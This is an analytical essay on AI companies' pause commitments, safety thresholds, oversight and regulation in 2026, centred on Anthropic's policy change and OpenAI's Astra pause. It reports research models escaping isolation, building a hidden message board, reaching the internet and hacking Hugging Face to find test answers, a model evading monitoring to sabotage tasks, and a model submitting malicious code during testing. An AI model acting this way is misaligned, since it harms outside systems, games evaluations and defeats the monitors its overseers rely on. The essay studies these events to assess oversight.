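Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, divided safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. In the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling got ahead of the safety procedures. In version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards to keep the risk acceptable.

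Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0 of its framework on 24 February 2026. Semafor described the old rule as a binary trigger and the new one as a more flexible set of responses. Anthropic's stated reason was that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, this "could result in a world that is less safe". An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

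A board member wrote that Anthropic was moving away from "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast because he expected the Sirens' song to overcome his judgement. The comparison is a good argument for the old policy, which was meant to bind the company before the temptation arrived, though Anthropic could reply that, unlike Odysseus, it has competitors.

Anthropic's policy now replaces the pledge with recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety goals, regular risk reports with some external review, and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Version 3.4, dated 8 July 2026, keeps this structure. The company now largely promises to disclose information rather than to act, though it still commits to maintaining at least its 2025 protections against chemical and biological weapons.

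Many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything, and asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't keep.

Whether Anthropic broke its pledge is debatable, because it had always said it would update the policy regularly, and it announced this change publicly. But a pledge meant to withstand competitive pressure has failed if the company withdraws it because of that pressure. The timing was also awkward, because in the same month Anthropic said it was finding it harder to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research, so the pledge was becoming more likely to require action. This doesn't prove that Anthropic changed the policy to avoid a pause, and a company that no longer intends to keep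 a promise should say so before anyone has to rely on it.

In an early test of the new policy in August, Anthropic published a 186-page report and said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report. Adequate safeguards would also have made a pause unnecessary under the old policy, so the outcome doesn't show whether dropping the pledge made any practical difference.

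### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's pause began with an accident in which other models broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the fullest account.

In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models for internal use. Many copies of these models worked in isolated environments where they were not supposed to communicate with one another or reach the internet. They found ways to do both through an internal service that supplied software packages, which became an unofficial message board. One copy left a note on 12 May asking others for a missing file, and by 26 May another had reached the internet.

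An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not see its significance. The security team blocked one route and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board. OpenAI then resumed its cybersecurity tests, and by 8 July the models had rebuilt the board.

One of those tests, ExploitGym, requires a model to exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it with weaker safeguards than its public products have, to measure the models' full abilities. The test has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some copies looked for the answers elsewhere, and 93 percent of the tasks they discussed on the message board were among those 198.

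The search led them to Hugging Face. Between 10 and 12 July they used exposed login credentials and previously unknown flaws to run commands on its servers and steal more credentials. One research model did most of this, but copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, already rated High for cybersecurity, also took part. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then disclosed it on 16 July. On 19 July OpenAI received an alert about suspicious activity. It connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July.

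Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know about the hack until a week after it happened. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the research model because it had underestimated what the model could do. A promise to stop is of little use if the people who could stop the work don't know that anything is wrong. OpenAI also resumed testing prematurely in early July, when it had fixed the visible problem but did not understand what the models were doing.

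OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. This is some reassurance about customers' use of the models, but not about testing, because capability tests have to run with few restrictions. The same danger will recur with each new model unless the test environment can contain the model.

### The Astra pause, in order

On 7 August, 17 days after disclosing its role in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical for cybersecurity, a conclusion it had reached the night before. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and limited network access, and let the rest continue. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools), including during training and testing.

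The next update, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), came out on 18 August. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. A significant number of Astra workloads also remained paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems, with safety research to be moved first.

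In July the models had been attacking Hugging Face for days before OpenAI noticed. OpenAI designed its new monitoring to raise an alert within 30 minutes of finding something concerning. Staff were expected to pause the activity behind the most serious alerts unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. The monitoring used about 20 percent more computing power.

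On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra. On 1 September, in "Path to Astra", OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The company released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first notice. OpenAI had not announced a release date before the pause, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 27 days the company would have needed anyway.

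Only the restrictions that began on 7 August followed from the cyber threshold, although people often describe all of these events as one pause. "Path to Astra" reports that the two-week halt in training followed the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra. The framework's Critical clause did not require a halt after an accident with a model that OpenAI had not rated Critical.

### The safeguards OpenAI cited for release

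OpenAI's case for release relied partly on Astra's resistance to jailbreaks. In the company's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, five of them would get past Astra's refusals at least once 36 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures cover only the model's own refusals. Automated filters also check for misuse, and accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk face stricter refusals.

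OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat what happened in July. It gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving them. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the forbidden targets in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. The difference is large and the test is very relevant, but the text of OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of tests, so readers can't estimate how often Astra might still try.

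The company also limited who could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, starting with a small group of testers. The approved defenders in Daybreak Blue were to get access later. OpenAI acknowledged that this would block some legitimate work on fixing flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The safeguards could also interrupt long tasks unrelated to security.

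Monitoring is the weakest part of the case. On the day of release, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to put incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected. However, OpenAI has found no sign that Astra hides messages in its reasoning, and the company's other tests suggest that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions.

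This makes some of the good news harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have misbehaved half as often, but some of the drop could be because the monitor missed more. The test with tempting targets is stronger evidence because it measured what Astra did rather than what it wrote about its intentions.

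### What the framework required

| OpenAI's 2025 framework | What OpenAI did in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Update the framework before any model reaches Critical (an expectation, not a promise) | Announced on 18 August that it would revise the framework, 11 days after it could no longer rule out Critical |
| Halt further development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards | Set stricter controls on 7 August, paused the Astra work that did not meet them and continued the rest |
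| Have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development | Monitored all Astra work with tools and moved workloads to more secure systems over several weeks |
| Have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk before release | Said on 1 September that it had met this requirement, and released the model two days later |

Whether OpenAI followed the halt clause depends on when the clause took effect. If it applied from 7 August, OpenAI should have stopped developing Astra unless the controls it announced that day already met a Critical standard. If it applied only from the formal rating on 1 September, the new safeguards were already in place, so the clause did not require a halt. The large training run had restarted four days before the announcement.

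On the favourable reading, the commitment worked. OpenAI acted before it was certain, told the public within a day, made real sacrifices, and released a model with much better protections than its predecessor's. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign. She argued that pacing is meant to give companies "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not to make them wait for a fixed period.

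On the other reading, OpenAI did not fully keep its commitment. The clause calls for a halt to development, but OpenAI stopped only the work that did not meet its new controls. While the model was waiting for release, OpenAI also wrote the standard that would end the pause. OpenAI did not mention a completed revision of the framework in either of its September announcements, although Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) had reported two weeks earlier that the revision was under way.

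Outside experts also questioned the timing and the lack of independent oversight. In *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, Constantin (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's test agents had escaped their environments at least three times in three weeks, and asked whether the company had acted in time. John Strand, who owns a security company, said in *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* (Muncaster, 2026) that AI companies had warned others about the need for safeguards more than a year earlier and then "didn't do it themselves".

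Both readings are partly right. The threshold worked well as an alarm, because reaching it changed what OpenAI did within hours, but it worked poorly as a limit, because no outsider could have used the framework to predict which work would stop or to say on 28 August whether OpenAI was entitled to restart the large run. OpenAI could have avoided most of this by writing its Critical standard earlier, as it had expected to. It could then have judged Astra's safeguards against a standard it had finished before knowing how much that standard would delay a particular model.

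### Whether stopping alone makes anyone safer

The main objection to halt commitments, which Anthropic raised in February, is that a company that stops may hand the lead to a less careful rival. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulators' involvement. Nick Mo, who runs a security company, told Muncaster that models with published weights already have similar hacking abilities, so limiting legitimate customers' access only makes defence harder.

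A pause makes the world less safe only if it adds more risk elsewhere than it removes at the company that pauses. Suppose a careful company's next model has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster and a rival's has a 3 percent chance, for a total of 5 percent. A pause would cut the careful company's risk to 1 percent. If the rival then gains customers, hurries and raises its own risk to 3.5 percent, the total falls to 4.5 percent. If the rival's risk instead rises to 4.5 percent, the total rises to 5.5 percent.

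The strength of the objection therefore depends heavily on how long the pause lasts. Customers are unlikely to leave in large numbers over a few weeks' delay, and 27 days is much shorter than the four to seven months by which models with published weights trailed the leaders in the British AI Security Institute's tests. The same tests are evidence against Mo's claim that the abilities are already similar. But a company could lose its lead during even a short pause if a rival that keeps its weights private is only weeks behind. The objection would be much stronger for a pause of a year or more, and a serious failure of safeguards might take that long to fix.

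The objection that a pause would let less careful rivals get ahead also assumes that the company considering it is the careful one, which every company can believe about itself. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. OpenAI's models had escaped their test environment, while Anthropic had accidentally given its models internet access. Staying ahead of less careful rivals is a poor reason for a company to continue if it can't contain its own models.

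In his November essay, Amodei calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. But he thinks the field now needs to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". He proposes that democratic governments and companies manage the pace together, and that the United States try to coordinate with China while keeping its export controls.

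Amodei's argument is strongest when he calls for rules that bind everyone, since these would remove much of the penalty for being the first to halt, but it is weaker on what Anthropic should do until those rules exist. He says that if Anthropic ever came to believe it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". This promise has no threshold, test or date, so nobody outside the company could tell when it should take effect. He also acknowledges that being the leading company gives Anthropic more influence over others' safety practices but speeds up the whole field.

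An agreement among companies could spare any one of them from having to halt first, but it could also expose them to antitrust claims. By August 2026 all the frontier AI companies had signed a public letter in favour of "pacing" the frontier, according to Axios. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that safety work need not wait for an exemption.

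Agreements between rivals to hold back products draw suspicion under competition law because they usually raise prices or leave customers with worse choices. A company that sets its own threshold and stops by itself has made no agreement with a competitor, so the lawsuit gives companies little reason to avoid unilateral halt commitments. The lawsuit does make it riskier for companies to agree privately to pause together. Companies that want their rivals to stop at the same point would face less legal risk if they asked a government to require it.

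## Who checks that a threshold was applied

When a company reports that its model is below a threshold, it has usually written the threshold, chosen and run the tests, and interpreted the results itself. It then decides whether to release the model, and it loses money if it finds that the model is above the threshold.

A company's own staff can distort an assessment without being dishonest. Suppose the result depends on five independent close calls. If neutral judges would decide each one in the company's favour half the time, all five would go the company's way in about 3 percent of assessments (0.5^5). If the company's staff decide each call in its favour 70 percent of the time, that rises to about 17 percent (0.7^5).

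### Who signs off inside the companies

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the chief executive, who makes the decision. Under the framework, the group cannot "filibuster", meaning it can't block a release by withholding its advice. The group does decide whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for sensitive material (OpenAI). This gives staff, but not the public, a way to notice if the chief executive overrules the group.

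Anthropic's May 2025 policy gave more people a formal role. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer received reports on each model's capabilities and safeguards. They shared their decisions with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Staff could report breaches anonymously, and complaints about the officer could go to board members. Anthropic had a duty to consult the trust on policy changes, but this duty did not give the trust a veto.

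Google DeepMind was much less specific in its 2025 framework. It left reviews of the framework to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", without specifying whether those bodies advise or decide.

### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the company's models attacked Hugging Face. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. An OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026), "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and described separate research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. As of 18 August the newspaper had not withdrawn its report.

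In both accounts, senior staff are responsible for separate risks, but the accounts differ on whether those staff still form a team. The important question for thresholds is whether someone holds biology and cybersecurity to the same standard of evidence. Jain may do this, but neither account makes this clear. OpenAI's legal compliance framework, published that May, lists a "Head of Preparedness" among the people who can propose changes to it (OpenAI). The company could clear up much of the confusion by announcing who holds that post and what staff they have.

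### The rewrite of OpenAI's framework

On 18 August OpenAI also announced that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework. Most of the document dates from December 2023, and the company thought it no longer fitted the systems it was building, as Constantin reported.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December. It rated Astra under the existing framework in September and was still using the High and Critical levels for GPT-6.2 in November.

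In the August announcement, OpenAI began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, stronger isolation for any system running model-written code, and network controls designed so that one compromised service would not by itself give a model access to the internet. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* grouped the company's safeguards by stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release.

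These are improvements, but they don't replace a threshold. The 2025 text still defines Critical and sets the terms for ending a halt. An outsider has to combine that text with several later posts to work out what OpenAI has promised. Changes to the framework have to go through the Safety Advisory Group, but OpenAI has made no such promise about its posts.

### Grading the documents

Stelling and colleagues, at the nonprofit SaferAI, graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the process. They scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion, giving 0 if the framework did not mention it. They gave less credit for discretionary wording such as "we may consider" than for a firm commitment.

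Overall scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent, with a median of 18. The table shows eight of the twelve companies.

| Company | Overall | Governance | Rule for halting | External audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (May 2025 policy) | 34% | 49% | 50% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 50% | 50% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 25% or less | 90% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 50% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 25% or less | 10% |
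| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 25% or less | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 50% | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 25% or less | 25% |

The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, which the graders call aspirational. But a company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. One caveat to G42's high score for audits is that SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

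The companies scored especially low on thresholds. All twelve scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk they would tolerate, and none defined it by combining a severity with a probability. Eight scored 10 percent or less for numerical capability thresholds.

Even the best halt rules scored only 50 percent. OpenAI's did not cover withdrawing a model already in use, and Meta's applied only if the model would "uniquely enable" an attack. xAI said only that it "may" shut a system down. Anthropic has since dropped the pledge that earned its score, so its overall score of 34 percent is for a policy that no longer applies.

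A grade for a document can't show what the company does. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a published summary of a model's tests and limits, although its framework included a commitment to share evaluation results. Anthropic left contractor chats without bioweapon filters for eleven months, which would not have changed its grade. Conversely, a company with careful but unpublished practices would score badly. A company also gets credit for having a process even if the process is bad, so it could earn credit for a precise threshold that it had set far too high.

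Rankings also depend on which evidence the graders consider. Meta finished one point ahead of Google DeepMind here, but the AI Lab Watch project, which also considers other evidence such as safety research, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent.

### What outside testers can see and stop

Outsiders who test a model can find things that they could not learn from reading a framework. They can find more with greater access, but how much their findings matter depends on what happens if they object.

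The British AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers, and its access can be deep. In July 2026 it tested Claude Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards off and internet access on, according to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The model submitted malicious code to a real software project during the test, which shows that outside testers need to contain a model as carefully as its developer does. The institute can publish its findings and warn ministers, but it has no legal power to delay a release.

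Outside evaluators often have little time before a release. SecureBio delivered its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra only four days before the launch. If SecureBio had found something that needed another month of testing, that testing could have been finished before the launch only if OpenAI had chosen to postpone it.

Access to a company's internal systems can reveal more than access to a model. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports several ways an agent could have avoided the monitoring. It also reports that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the testing began, which no test of a finished model would have exposed. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to those runs, though the researchers could not require this.

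Companies have begun to make such access more regular through embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company for a time. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The protocols cover a secure on-site environment, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, dispute handling and publication timing, but their outline does not mention a right to delay a release. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, after committing to give them access like an employee's (Amodei).

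Rules on publishing outside evaluators' findings matter almost as much as the evaluators' access. In the SaferAI study, all twelve frameworks scored zero on committing not to interfere with those findings. If a company can edit or suppress a critical report, readers can't infer anything from its silence about outside testing.

Anthropic also uses outside reviewers for some of its risk reports. The reviewers can ask for better tests, as they did for Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic's policy leaves the decision to the company, so a critical review could embarrass Anthropic without stopping it.

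A permanent veto would give an outside reviewer a great deal of power over a product it doesn't have to sell. A more modest rule would let the reviewer delay a release once, for perhaps 30 days, if it published its reasons. The company would have to answer the objection before release, and a mistaken reviewer could do only limited damage.

### What the law requires

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now regulate the frameworks, but each leaves the company to choose its own thresholds.

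California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that covers internal use of their models as well as releases. A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, with audits starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the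 Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The written rules of the European code of practice go further. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and signatories must submit their frameworks to the EU AI Office. A signatory may continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. The signatory makes that determination itself, using criteria it must define and justify.

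| Law | Must the company set a threshold? | Must it keep to its own? | Must it ever stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | yes, its own | yes | only if its framework requires it |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | yes, its own | apparently, as in California | apparently only if its framework requires it |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | apparently, its own | apparently, with audits from 2028 | apparently only if its framework requires it |
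| EU code of practice | yes, its own measurable tiers | yes, if it signs | yes, if it judges the risk unacceptable |

The American fines are small. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that New York's law will cover, takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours. A fine might still hurt because it would give customers and courts an official finding that the company broke its word.

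Enforcing a company's own promises gives it a reason to promise less. If one company commits to halt when a model passes a test, and another writes that it "may consider" halting, only the first can clearly break its commitment. Regulators could counter this by requiring a minimum level of detail, such as a numerical threshold for each main test and a stated response if a model exceeds it.

The value of the Illinois audits will depend on what the auditors examine. Anthropic's 2025 policy provided for outside compliance reviews roughly once a year, but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Under that limit, an auditor could confirm that a company ran every test it promised, even if the tests were too weak to detect dangerous capabilities.

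### When the American government intervened

The American government has intervened more forcefully than any of these laws require. In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats these interventions as licensing in practice.

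Outsiders can therefore stop a release quickly, but this episode is a poor example of applying a threshold. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Without that information, companies can't know in advance which test results would lead the government to object, and the public can't tell whether the government treats all companies alike.

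### Proposals for limits that bind everyone

In late 2026, three of the companies that such rules would govern proposed common limits. OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. These limits should change over time, and developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents the limits as a way to preserve human control. In a separate policy paper, OpenAI asked governments to set shared "safety bars" for when development should slow or stop.

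OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

*Perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)*

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it a probability of one in two has a perplexity of 2.

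A model's perplexity is hard to dispute once everyone agrees on the test text, and companies can measure it during training. But perplexity measures general ability, and two models with the same score could differ greatly in their knowledge of virology. It would therefore work best as a trigger for biological and cyber tests, not as a substitute for them. Companies would also have to measure it on the same text in the same way, and keep that text out of training data.

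OpenAI wants the first shared check to cover how well people can monitor a model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal specifies neither the first cutoff nor the evidence needed to pass. In the commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is a little harsh, because a common measure would be useful even before anyone agreed on a cutoff, although a limit can't stop anything until it has one.

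Amodei's proposal is clearer about who could stop a model. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarises his five principles for legislation:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or begin using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test frontier models for dangers including biology and cybersecurity, and the government could block releases, internal use and training.
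- Embedded evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees to safety practices and risk controls.
- A "speed limit" would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a much more capable model could help build its successors.
- Legislation would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The power to block training and internal use would cover incidents like the one at Hugging Face. Amodei would require a defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", which would address the main weakness of the June intervention. He does not define the "unacceptable risk" that would justify blocking a model.

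Anthropic has adopted some of this voluntarily. It waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research aimed at improving future models. It also delayed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. No threshold triggered that delay, so it shows that the company is willing to slow down, but it doesn't show when a threshold would require the company to do so.

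Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of models that advance the frontier before they are released. It also proposes that legislators give governments in advance the authority to intervene. Intervention would start with demands for information, tests and safeguards, and could progress to restrictions on computing power or stronger public control, giving officials options between doing nothing and forcing a withdrawal. Microsoft also asks for an "evidence-based conversation" about whether some capabilities should be off-limits.

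| Proposal | What would trigger a check | Who could stop a model | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | successive capability thresholds, measured partly by perplexity | not specified | no first cutoff or pass mark |
| Amodei | training, internal use or release of a frontier model | the government | no definition of unacceptable risk |
| Microsoft | release of a model that advances the frontier | the government, in graduated steps | no list of forbidden capabilities |

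The proposals would work better together. OpenAI offers a common measure, Amodei offers a power to block, and Microsoft offers intermediate steps. But none includes a threshold for biological weapons or cyberattacks that a tester could apply today. All three also come from large companies, which can afford compliance costs that might keep smaller competitors out.

Legislation may take time. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's ideas have met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expected the Trump administration to veto anything they passed.

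### The case against fixing thresholds in law now

The best argument for waiting is that legislators would probably choose the wrong number. Suppose a legislature had adopted the 15 percent limit on virology questions from xAI's early draft and applied it to what models know, regardless of whether they refuse to answer. Claude Mythos 5.1 would be illegal, and some of the models available in mid-2025 probably would be too. The laboratory trial that summer did not show that those models were safe, but a score of 15 percent would have been weak grounds for a ban.

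A number fixed in law can also be too lenient, because a model that passes the legal test has a kind of official approval even if experts have since found a new danger. Legislators would struggle to update the test quickly enough, since companies now retire tests within months.

A strict domestic limit might also help foreign competitors. Amodei takes this objection seriously and would combine domestic regulation with export controls on chips and stronger protection for model weights. These measures might preserve an American lead but would do little about capable models whose weights are already public.

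These are good reasons not to write a test score into a statute, but much weaker reasons to leave the whole decision with the company. A law could require each company to set numerical marks before testing, give a qualified outsider enough access to check the results, and let a regulator delay a release for a limited time. The regulator could update the marks as the tests improve, and would have to publish them and its reasons. The regulator would still make mistakes, but companies could see the rule in advance and appeal its decisions.

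### A checklist for one company's claim

For a claim that a model is below a threshold, a reader can check the following:

1. **The wording.** Find the version of the framework that applied on the release date, and check whether the company changed the threshold shortly before.
2. **The meaning of "below".** A model may lack the capability, or it may have the capability behind safeguards. The second claim needs evidence about the safeguards.
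3. **The model tested.** Look for a version close to the final one, without refusals, and with the tools and computing budget a serious attacker would have.
4. **The marks.** The company should have published the result that would trigger action before it ran the test. If the model exceeded a mark, look for the reason the company gave for overriding it.
5. **The number of attempts.** If a model failed every time, divide 3 by the number of attempts for a rough 95 percent upper limit on its success rate. This works best above about 30 attempts.
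6. **The gaps.** Compare the tests with each part of the threshold. A part with no test, or a test with no mark, is a part the company hasn't ruled out.
7. **The outsiders.** Find out what they had access to, for how long, whether they could publish freely, and whether they reported before the company decided.
8. **The decision.** Look for who approved the release and whether the company's own advisers disagreed.
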